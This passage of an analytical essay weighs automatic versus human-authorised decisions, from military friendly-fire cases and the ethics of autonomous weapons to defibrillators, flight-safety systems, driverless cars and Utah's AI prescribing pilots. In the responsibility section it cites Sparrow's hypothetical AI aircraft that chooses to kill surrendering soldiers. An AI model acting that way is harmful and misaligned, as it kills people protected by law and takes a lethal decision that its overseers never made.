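Identification failed in most of these cases. Narrower criteria would probably have saved the Tornado, and the Vincennes's crew needed only to read the aircraft's height correctly from their own displays. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft in addition to better friend-or-foe equipment. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly code should go and look at the other aircraft. That might have saved the F-15Es, but visual checks can also fail. In 1994 two American pilots flew past a pair of US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. A review summarised in *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) also found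 failures of command, communication and coordination.

Wrong settings are easier to correct, because somebody can check them before an attack. Blocking the Jarrett's gun from firing towards the Missouri would have prevented the hits, but it would have left a gap in the frigate's defence. Taking Patriot out of automatic mode would have made the standby order a real second check. The Iranian unit should have checked its radar's alignment after moving.

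Communication failures left people without information that somebody else had. The battery that shot down the Tornado needed a working link to its headquarters, and the Iranian operator needed a rule that silence from the command centre meant he could not fire. The watch on the Gettysburg needed to know that the friend-or-foe equipment was unreliable, so that it could have required a second source of identification before firing at anything unknown.

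The best protection against mechanical failure is a part that works even if everything else breaks. At Lohatla, a solid stop on the mounting could have kept the barrels inside the safe arc. Equipment faults also contributed to several of the identification errors. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after take-off. Such a test would probably have exposed the Tornado's fault hours before the Patriot crew saw the aircraft.

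Many of these checks would help whether a person or a computer made the final decision. An automatic weapon would have lacked the same friend-or-foe reply that the Gettysburg's captain lacked. The Navy later found the friend-or-foe software problem across its Aegis ships, so human authorisation did not protect the fleet from a shared fault.

### Why the list cannot show which method is safer

Death tolls don't show whether people or automated systems make safer firing decisions. People decided to fire in the two airliner shootdowns of 1988 and 2020, which killed 466, while the two Patriot accidents killed three. But an airliner carries far more people than a fighter. People also make most decisions to fire, so they would account for most accidents even if they were safer. A fair comparison would require the number of engagements in each mode, which no armed force publishes.

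Patriot's error rate in the 2003 Iraq war depends heavily on the denominator. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, so 18% of engagements were errors. That figure is very uncertain, because with so few engagements the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The danger to a pilot was about 1 in 20,000 per flight, based on the war's 41,000 coalition flights. The error rate per observation would be lower still, since the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

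The average also combines different threats. Hawley describes all 11 engagements as ballistic missile engagements, but Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Nine of the other ten engagements were against real missiles. Neither official summary mentions any correct engagement of an anti-radiation missile. These figures give some support to automatic fire at ballistic missiles, but none to automatic fire under the broad criteria that the Tornado met.

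Crews also tend to use automatic modes when an attack is heavy and mistakes are more likely. Suppose a navy had complete records, with these invented results:

| Conditions | Wrongful engagements, automatic | Wrongful engagements, human authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Light attack | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Heavy attack | 32 of 800 (4%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| All engagements | 33 of 1,000 (3.3%) | 22 of 1,200 (1.8%) |

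Automatic fire is safer than human-authorised fire in both light and heavy attacks, but it looks worse overall because the navy uses it mostly in heavy attacks, where accidents are more common. If crews instead used automatic mode only over empty sea, its record would make it look safer than it is.

A comparison limited to wrongful engagements would leave out deaths from missed attacks. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles while the ship's Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died. When the Vincennes entered the same waters a year later, every captain there knew that hesitation had led to deaths on the Stark. Automatic systems can also fail to fire. In February 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software stopped a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia from engaging an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers.

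The comparison should also include successful engagements. By the time of the Gettysburg accident, the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times, according to Air Force Times. That figure does not show how often crews fired, in which mode, or how many friendly aircraft an officer spared by refusing a shot.

After the second Patriot accident, the US Air Force stopped the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. They shot down no more friendly aircraft during the invasion, but they also did not launch again, so this record does not show how well the restriction would work in an engagement. Hawley points out that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after the restriction, and that such missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain approval.

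## Moral objections that a low error rate does not answer

Suppose that armed forces published complete records showing that automatic weapons kill fewer people by mistake than officers do in the same conditions. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks this would make such weapons permissible and perhaps obligatory. Several philosophers and lawyers disagree. Their objections are about who or what decides to kill, and would apply however rarely the decision was wrong.

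### Arkin's argument

The argument appears in Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* and in a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Wars will continue, and some soldiers will go on breaking the laws of war.
2. The right standard for a machine is how well soldiers obey those laws, not perfection.
3. Engineers can eventually build machines that obey them better than soldiers do in comparable circumstances.
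4. Using these machines instead of soldiers would then kill fewer civilians.
5. Armed forces may use a weapon that spares civilians, and may have a duty to use it if the alternatives kill more.

If all five premises are true, using the machines is permissible and possibly a duty. Arkin writes only that there "may even exist a moral imperative", which he compares to Human Rights Watch's view that armies should use precision-guided bombs in cities. He does not think the machines exist yet. He lists telling fighters from civilians among the unsolved problems, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. In a later debate, he limited the machines' use to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter. Those missions involve shooting at people, so his argument applies to much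 more than guns that defend ships.

Arkin supports the first premise partly with a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians by damaging property unnecessarily or by hitting or kicking someone. 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. To support the third premise, he points out that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It also feels no anger or panic, and it need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as the crew of the USS Vincennes apparently did.

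The survey shows that soldiers behave badly, but not how often they kill the wrong person, which is the rate a machine would have to improve on. A fair comparison would also require the machine and the soldiers to perform the same task. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that a weapon is reliable only for a particular task and a particular user. A robot that outperforms sentries on a closed border might do much worse than they would in a market.

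Arkin's comparison of autonomous weapons with human soldiers also leaves out some alternatives. A soldier who operates a weapon by remote control is out of danger and so, like an autonomous weapon, can wait before firing. Software that recognises civilians better than people do could advise a soldier instead of replacing one. Before an army gave up human authorisation on Arkin's grounds, it would need evidence that the machine alone did better than a remote operator or a soldier advised by software.

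Finally, automated weapons that kill fewer civilians in each war could still raise total civilian deaths by making wars more common. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in a 2013 report that governments may use force more readily when their own soldiers are not at risk. If the weapons killed 30% fewer civilians in each war but made wars 50% more common, civilian deaths would rise by 5%.

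Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, rejects the second premise. He argues in *Robots and respect* (2016) that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot excuse this by saying that other soldiers kill three. He thinks the proper standard is perfection, because soldiers could obey the law every time even if few do. On his account, Arkin's argument works only if the number of deaths is all that matters.

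Sparrow is right that a good average record does not excuse a careless killing. But his standard is difficult to apply to human armies. A general who sends ten thousand young soldiers into a city knows that some of them will break the law. If sending them can still be acceptable, knowing that a machine will sometimes make mistakes is not enough to rule out using it.

### Who answers for a death

In an earlier paper, *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI recognises that they want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because prisoners are expensive to guard. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow thinks there is nobody to put on trial here.

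When an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target, it may be unfair to blame anyone. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and they could not have predicted everything the system would learn. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander did not order the attack and could not control the AI's choice. Punishing the AI makes no sense unless it can suffer. Child soldiers pose a similar problem, since their commanders do not fully control them and the children are too young to be blamed.

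Sparrow argues that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, as the minimum respect owed to the enemy, so it would be wrong to use a weapon if nobody could fairly answer for the people it killed. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, describes the argument from this "responsibility gap" as one of the most popular arguments of principle against autonomous weapons.

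For a ship's automatic gun, responsibility is fairly easy to assign. The captain decided when to switch it on, and the designers decided which speeds and headings would make it fire. Sparrow largely accepts this. In 2007 he compared existing weapons to artillery, where the officer who gives the order remains responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. In 2016 he distinguished automatic guns such as Phalanx from the weapons that worried him.

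*The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies the reply to Sparrow's own example. Nothing would have happened if the commander had not activated the weapon, and the commander was free not to. The paper concludes that the commander had enough control to deserve blame.

A person who activates a weapon deserves blame only if they could have foreseen roughly what might follow. Suppose an automated weapon kills a family in a van. If testers had warned that it confused vans with armoured vehicles, and the commander still sent it to a busy road, the commander is to blame. If the designers knew about the fault and kept quiet, the designers are to blame. But if everyone did careful work and the software failed in a way nobody could reasonably have expected, the commander would be punished for bad luck. Military law has a similar limit. Heyns noted that commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes that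 they knew or should have known about, and he doubted that commanders would understand a weapon's programming well enough for this rule to apply.

Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which no one person deserves much blame, such as those of the British Tornado's crew in 2003. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in any war, but objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. His objection is therefore weak against a gun with fixed limits over empty sea, and much stronger against software that keeps learning while it searches a town. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* argues, however, that unpredictability does not necessarily make a self-learning weapon unacceptable under restricted conditions.

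Governments could decide in advance who will be responsible for what the weapon does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts the blame beforehand. The victims' relatives would then at least know whom to hold to account. But the arrangement still blames someone for events they could not control, and the fact that they volunteered removes only part of the unfairness.

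A better reply comes from *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), which attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and not to the technology. If a government fields a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict, people can blame it for that decision. But if the weapon kills a family, Sparrow thinks we owe it to them to hold someone responsible for their deaths, and blaming a minister for a reckless purchase does not do that. Officials may also try to avoid both kinds of blame by blaming an algorithm, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls "agency laundering".

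### Dignity and the value of a life

Heyns thought autonomous weapons might be wrong even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. He believed that a person must make the decision to kill and take moral responsibility for it, and that if machines may not make this decision, no level of technical competence can justify letting them. His report cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the law of war implicitly requires a human to decide to use lethal force, so any killing without such a decision is arbitrary. Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons cannot understand the value of a life and reduce people to "data points".

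Opponents of autonomous weapons often say that these weapons violate human dignity, but they rarely define dignity, as ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) notes. The objection seems to need two claims, first that a killing respects the victim's dignity only if whoever decides on it can grasp what the victim's life is worth, and second that no person makes that decision when a machine selects the victim.

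Ordinary warfare poses a problem for both claims. An artillery crew shelling a trench does not consider each soldier in it individually. Sparrow gives the example of an officer who launches a cruise missile at a point 1,000 km away and probably has no idea who is there. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* quotes the analyst Paul Scharre, who finds no tradition of granting enemies "the right to die a dignified death in war", but replies that this misses the point. Still, Scharre's remark shows that anyone raising the objection must give some reason for treating a machine's choice differently from a shell's path.

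Landmines are a less helpful comparison for defenders of autonomous weapons, because most states have banned the kind that targets people. Heyns thought these mines were banned partly because they kill without human judgment. *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a 2006 proposal by Canning, a US Navy engineer, attributes the ban instead to the fact that mines stay lethal for decades after a war. If Heyns is right, the ban is a precedent for prohibiting autonomous weapons, but Canning's reason would not apply to a weapon that switches itself off.

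People can also kill without giving the victim any thought. By Heyns's standard, the 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described to +972 Magazine were hardly better than a machine's approval. The dignity objection therefore condemns careless human authorisation too, and an army cannot meet it just by having a person approve each strike. Supporters of the objection can answer that the officer was able to consider each suspect's life and did wrong by failing to, whereas a machine could never do so.

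In 2016 Sparrow looked for a firmer basis for objecting to autonomous weapons in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that soldiers must treat even their enemies as persons. On this view, if the robot does the killing, nobody has treated the victim as a person. But if the robot is a tool, the commander who launches it may have as much of a relationship with the victim as an officer who launches a cruise missile has with the people it kills.

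Sparrow concluded that the argument depends largely on convention. Many people think that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, and he thinks this shared meaning makes the act disrespectful. He compares it to mutilating a corpse, which is wrong even though the corpse cannot suffer. A published response, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory.

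An argument from convention can weaken if public attitudes change, and it depends on exactly what people dislike. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes in nine countries, distinguishes a system's role in killing from how much authority people delegate to it. A gun that shoots down missiles has a great deal of authority but is not meant to kill anyone, so revulsion at "killer robots" is poor evidence that people object to such a gun.

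Philosophers have not settled whether it matters morally that a machine, rather than a human combatant, kills someone. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it would. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, reframes the problem as violence by non-conscious things against conscious beings, and finds that the leading arguments do not establish that such violence necessarily violates dignity. Sharkey (2018) recommends that opponents of autonomous weapons not rely on dignity alone, since other weapons compromise it too.

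A ban would also be hard to enforce on weapons that can work either with or without human authorisation. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) points out that if a turret on a base shoots an intruder, nobody outside may be able to tell whether a guard approved the shot. Firing without approval may still be wrong, even if nobody can detect it.

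### Mercy and refusing an order

The law of war limits whom soldiers may kill but does not oblige them to kill everyone they lawfully could, so a soldier may let an exhausted enemy walk away. Heyns feared that machines built to meet the legal minimum would never show more restraint than the law requires, and that replacing soldiers with them would remove the chance of compassion.

An error rate does not capture this loss. The planted-error tests described earlier count an officer's decision not to fire at a real enemy as a mistake, and they would count the soldier's decision to spare the exhausted man as one too.

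Arkin replies that soldiers who are free to show mercy are also free to take revenge. In the 2006 survey, 17% of soldiers and marines thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and losing a comrade was associated with more violations. If that freedom leads to more murders than acts of mercy, civilians may be safer without it.

One of Arkin's own examples suggests that discretion may save many lives. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War. Only 15% had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80% had been able to. Arkin treats this as a lack of "offensive spirit". If the figures are right, some of those men were probably frightened, but others may have been unwilling to kill. A machine in their place would have fired.

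*Crimes of dispassion* disputes the idea that removing emotion makes killing more humane. It argues that people lose moral restraint when killing becomes routine and officially authorised, and that autonomous weapons would make this worse for both their users and their targets.

Soldiers' ability to refuse unlawful orders is harder to replace than their mercy. Heyns's report repeats an observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. Designers could program a machine to refuse some orders, such as one to fire at a hospital. But whoever controls the software could delete that rule from every machine overnight, whereas a ruler who wants to shoot demonstrators has to find many soldiers willing to do it. Arkin's point about abuses is a weaker reply here, because although obedient machines would prevent crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative, they would also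 make it easier for leaders to carry out crimes.

### Why "materiel only" matters morally

The strength of each objection depends on what the weapon is shooting at:

| Objection | Uncrewed missile | Attacking aircraft with a crew | Person on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fairly answer for the death | Applies only if the weapon kills someone by mistake | Weak if the engagement criteria are simple and fixed | Strong if the software's choices are hard to predict |
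| The process cannot grasp the value of a life | Does not apply | Applies, though the crew are attacking | Applies fully |
| There is no room for mercy or refusal | Does not apply | Applies if the crew stop fighting | Applies fully |

A missile cannot surrender, and nobody owes it respect or mercy. Madock, a philosopher at the University of Florida, argues more generally that objections about reasons, respect or responsibility cannot show that autonomous weapons are always wrong, because a war between machines in which nobody died would have to be permissible. These objections may still show that it is wrong to use autonomous weapons against people. A person on foot can surrender, and Sparrow points out that a computer may be unable to tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush.

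Canning proposed a similar rule in 2006, "let the machines target other machines", with people deciding when the target was a person. He said machines should target the bow or the arrow, never the archer. He proposed this partly because providing a human operator for every armed robot was expensive, but he also wanted the machines to warn enemies first, so that they could abandon their weapons and live. He quoted a military lawyer who saw no legal difference, in many situations, between targeting an armed fighter and targeting the fighter's gun, so the reason for limiting machines to targeting weapons and equipment is mainly moral and political.

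Canning's rule that automated systems should target weapons rather than people loses much of its moral force when people cannot get away from their weapons. A pilot has no time to abandon an aircraft in the seconds before a ship's gun fires. Canning accepted that people might die as "a secondary consequence" of attacks on their weapons. This reasoning has some merit, because the ship would be just as safe if the attacking aircraft were empty, so its captain need not want the pilot dead. But the captain knows that destroying the aircraft will probably kill the pilot. The same reasoning would allow a turret to fire at the rifle in a man's hands and treat his death as incidental.

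The sailors' lives also count, so if a crewed aircraft dives at a ship and leaves no time for a human decision, firing automatically may be justified to save them. The justification is then the shortage of time and the lives at stake, as in the expected-loss rule, and calling the aircraft materiel adds very little to it.

A navy can often avoid the problem by treating the aircraft and its missiles differently. A gun could automatically engage missiles like those that hit the USS Stark, while an officer decided whether to shoot at the aircraft that fired them. The American exemption for materiel targets does not distinguish between the two. An exemption for uncrewed materiel would, but the weapon would then need a reliable way to tell a large drone from a crewed aircraft.

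## Medical devices, aircraft and cars that act without human approval

Some machines in hospitals, cockpits and cars also act without a person approving each action. Most of them protect or treat the same people they put at risk, so moral objections to killing by machine have little force against them. The practical questions about automatic weapons still apply:

1. Is there too little time for a person to decide?
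2. Is the trigger something a machine can measure?
3. Do fixed limits bound where the machine acts, for how long and with what effect?
4. Can someone stop it?
5. Do results from the conditions of use show that removing a person's approval reduces total harm?
6. Does a named person or body answer for what the machine does?

These six tests come from the evidence on defensive weapons and are not an official standard.

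### Defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the patient loses consciousness within seconds. An electric shock can restore a normal rhythm if it comes soon enough. Valenzuela and colleagues (2000) studied casinos whose security guards carried defibrillators. After a witnessed collapse, 74% of the patients who received a shock within three minutes survived, compared with 49% of those shocked later.

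An automated external defibrillator reads the heart's electrical signal through two pads on the chest and determines whether a shock would help. The usual kind then prompts the rescuer to press a button. A fully automatic one warns everybody to stand clear and then delivers the shock without anyone pressing a button.

Saving time is a weak reason to remove a defibrillator's shock button, because pressing it takes about a second. The rescuer's approval also adds little medical judgment, since most rescuers cannot read a heart rhythm and the machine will not give a shock that it has not advised. But the rescuer can see that someone is still touching the patient, which the machine may not detect. The European Resuscitation Council's 2010 guidelines cited a manikin study in which untrained nursing students made fewer safety errors with a fully automatic device, but noted that there were no data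 from real patients.

There is much better evidence that a defibrillator can recognise a dangerous rhythm. In 1997 the American Heart Association recommended that these devices detect more than 90% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation and withhold a shock from more than 99% of normal rhythms. It asked for tests on at least 100 samples of normal rhythm. By the 3/n rule, 100 samples without an error support an upper limit of 3% on the error rate, not 1%, so the minimum test could not show that a device met the 99% target.

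Macdonald and colleagues (2001) reviewed 3,448 readings taken by automated external defibrillators in real emergencies. The devices recognised 81% of the rhythms that needed a shock and correctly withheld a shock in 99.9% of the other readings. User mistakes caused many of the missed shocks. In the Public Access Defibrillation Trial (2004), volunteers in some communities learned only cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), while volunteers in other communities also had defibrillators. With defibrillators, 30 of 128 patients survived, compared with 15 of 107 without them, and nobody received an inappropriate shock.

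Rescuers attach the pads only to someone who has collapsed and seems lifeless, which makes it more likely that a shock the defibrillator advises is correct. If a quarter of those patients need a shock, Macdonald's figures imply that 99.6% of advised shocks are correct.

The case for letting an implanted defibrillator act alone is stronger, because the patient may be unconscious and nobody else may be in the room. The device monitors the heart for years through a wire, and gives a shock or a burst of rapid pacing if the heart beats too fast for too long. Bardy and colleagues (2005) tested it in a trial of 2,521 people with heart failure. Over a median of nearly four years, 22% of those with a defibrillator died, compared with 29% of those who took a placebo.

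The devices were often wrong. Poole and colleagues (2008) found that of the 811 patients with a defibrillator in that trial, 182 had received at least one appropriate shock and 141 at least one inappropriate shock, with some receiving both. A navy would switch off guns that hit friendly aircraft nearly that often. The patients were still better off on average because an inappropriate shock is painful and frightening but seldom kills, while untreated fibrillation nearly always does.

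A later trial asked whether the devices needed to act so quickly. Moss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years:

| Setting | When the device treats a fast heartbeat | Patients who first received inappropriate treatment | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | From 170 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds, or from 200 after 1 second | 20% | 7% |
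| High-rate | From 200 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 3% |
| Delayed | From 170 beats a minute after 60 seconds, from 200 after 12, or from 250 after 2.5 | 5% | 4% |

Many fast heart rhythms stop by themselves, so having the defibrillator wait avoided a lot of unnecessary treatment. The difference in deaths was statistically significant for the high-rate setting but not quite for the delayed one. Designers had apparently underestimated how much time there was, and patients received unnecessary shocks as a result.

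Implanted defibrillators do well on most of the other tests. Each device can affect only one heart, and a doctor can normally suspend its shocks by holding a magnet over it. The manufacturer is responsible for the equipment and the doctor for the settings. However, faults can affect many patients at once. In 2007 Medtronic withdrew a wire that could fracture and produce false signals, causing unnecessary shocks. About 268,000 had already been implanted, and removing one carried its own risks.

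### Aircraft that take over from the pilot

F-16 pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a tight turn, are disoriented or are concentrating on a target. Such crashes caused about a quarter of F-16 losses and three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the developers of Auto GCAS, a system meant to prevent them. The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014.

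The computer compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up immediately. When that path is about to come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can override it.

The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid the ground. They put the system's main purpose last because fighter pilots often fly low deliberately, and an unnecessary climb could expose them to enemy fire or cause a collision with another aircraft. Pilots would also switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

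The designers therefore needed to limit nuisance activations. Published accounts of the test flights describe a threshold of about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could avoid the ground. A pilot who knows the ground is there has nearly always started to pull up by then. If the system waits until less time than that remains, its activation is good evidence that the pilot cannot respond or has not noticed the danger. A ship's gun has no equivalent evidence to rely on, because an officer who says nothing about a track may agree with the computer or may be busy.

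Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, has credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. One was a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in 2016 and was diving at more than 650 knots when the system recovered the aircraft. Some of the 13 might have survived without it, and the count leaves out any harm from unnecessary activations. But the case for automatic action is about as strong as it can be when the person who would otherwise have to approve it is unconscious.

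Boeing's MCAS, a system on the 737 MAX airliner, also moved the controls without the pilots' approval. It contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing had added it to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, not to respond to emergencies that left pilots no time. A false reading from a single sensor could trigger it, and it could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. The pilots could cut power to the motor it used, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

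Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react to a fault of this kind in about four seconds. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. Pilots could therefore override MCAS in principle, but might not have time to. The same problem arises when a weapon has a hold-fire button that its operator has no time to press.

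### Diagnosing eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness. Doctors can usually prevent this if they find the damage early, but many patients never have their eyes checked. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye and decides whether the patient should see a specialist. Ordinary clinic staff take the photographs, and no doctor has to interpret them.

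The disease develops over months or years, so a doctor has plenty of time to look at the photographs. The case for removing the doctor depends on accuracy and access.

The developers fixed the required accuracy before the trial, which made it harder to explain away a poor result. According to Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), the software had to exceed 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) and 82.5% specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears). Among 819 patients with usable results, it achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. It missed about 25 of the 198 patients who had the disease, and roughly three in four of its referrals were correct.

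Specialists also miss cases, and patients who never see one get no diagnosis. The paper cites earlier studies in which eye doctors examining patients directly detected between 33% and 73% of cases, judged against a similarly strict standard.

Wolf and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on access in 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the automated examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those given an ordinary referral had an eye examination within six months. If the software's sensitivity were the same in this group, it would find 87% of the disease. A specialist who made no mistakes would find only about 22%, because the other patients would not turn up.

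In the naval example, d in the expected-loss rule was the chance that waiting for a person would let a missile through. Here it is the chance that a patient goes undiagnosed because a doctor has to be involved, which can be high even when nothing is urgent. But a diagnosis does not by itself prevent blindness. Of the young people the software referred, 64% saw a specialist, and the trial did not measure how many kept their sight as a result.

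The remaining tests are easier to pass. The software recommends referrals but does not treat patients, a doctor can always order another examination, and the company has accepted liability for the software's diagnoses. But a patient whom the software wrongly clears may feel safe enough to skip their next examination, so a missed case may do more harm than it first appears.

### Driverless cars

A driverless car may have a second or two to brake for a child in the road, which is too little time for someone in a remote office to approve the braking. But the company created this shortage of time by removing the driver. Drivers steer and brake continuously and do not approve a computer's choices one at a time, so it is useful to compare the driverless car with a human driver.

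Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a comparison covering 127 million miles up to September 2025. Its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer causing any injury. The counts include crashes that were other people's fault. A separate analysis of 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo (2024) found two liability claims for injuries, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

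These differences are large and unlikely to be due entirely to flattering assumptions. Still, Waymo helped to produce both comparisons and chooses where its cars drive. The estimate for human drivers depends on corrections for unreported crashes, and it includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A sober, attentive driver in a modern car would be harder to beat. The miles were mostly on city streets in good weather, so they are weak evidence about safety in snow or on motorways, and they are not evidence about other companies' cars.

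Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. The calculation again uses the 3/n rule, and it holds only if nobody changes the software during those miles.

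Stopping a car is more complicated than making a gun hold fire. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

In December 2025 a power cut turned off many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many asked at once that the staff fell behind, and cars blocked junctions while they waited. The incident shows how a human check that works on an ordinary day can fail when many cars need it at the same time, much as a saturation attack overwhelms a defence with simultaneous targets.

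### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments in Utah. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI decides whether to prescribe a cream and which one. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the service costs $4.99 a month and has three stages of review by doctors.

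ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes a blog post in which the company described the stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, doctors check a 10% sample each month, along with any case that involves a side effect or that the AI passed to a person. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

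This is a sensible way to remove approval, because doctors can measure the AI's errors before patients depend on it. But the numbers are small. If nobody finds an error, the 3/n rule gives these limits:

| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Patients who could be affected in every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
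| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

With five disagreements in 100 cases, the company would still meet the pilot programme's 95% agreement standard, but the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because doctors can miss the AI's mistakes. If they noticed only half of them, 100 cases without a reported error would be compatible with an error rate of about 6%.

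Rare dangers are harder to test. The AI must turn away patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, are under 18, or have severe acne, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office calls these exclusions "hard stops", and a pilot cannot advance if the AI has missed any. If 5 of the first 100 patients should be excluded and the AI catches all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients in future. The office says the first stage needs "hundreds of cases", which would be better than the company's 100 but would not solve this problem.

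The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those cases were independent and realistic, and the system made no errors, they would put the upper limit on its error rate at about 0.03%. But Fadul gave no error rate, and prepared test cases may be easier than photographs that patients take in poor light.

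For acne creams, the planned numbers are probably enough to let doctors review prescriptions after the AI issues them. The AI may prescribe only a short list of treatments that patients put on the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. A mistaken prescription will usually mean sore skin or a few wasted weeks. Patients can stop using the cream and can message a doctor at any time. If this happened to 60 people in 10,000, many patients would accept that risk to avoid a long wait and an expensive appointment.

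The evidence for the move to monthly samples is weaker. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets 1% of them wrong. A 10% sample would contain one of the ten errors on average, and in about a third of months it would contain none. Reviews of side effects would catch some of the others, but only those that patients noticed and reported.

Acne treatment is not urgent, so a doctor could review a prescription the next day without harm. Nolla's argument, like the one for automated eye examinations, is about access to care. It is weaker for acne, which can scar if untreated but seldom does harm comparable to blindness. Utah has not yet measured whether the service helps people who would otherwise go untreated.

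### Renewing riskier drugs

Since January 2026 another company, Doctronic, has been using AI in Utah to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The AI can renew about 190 drugs, including treatments for diabetes, high blood pressure and heart failure. In the first stage doctors approve renewals before they are issued, in the second they review them afterwards, and in the third the AI works mostly alone.

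The original rule would have let Doctronic leave the first stage after 250 renewals in total, or little more than one for each drug. A perfect record on asthma inhalers would have been almost no evidence of how well it handled a heart drug. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 renewals, and it removed two drugs from the list. One was flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

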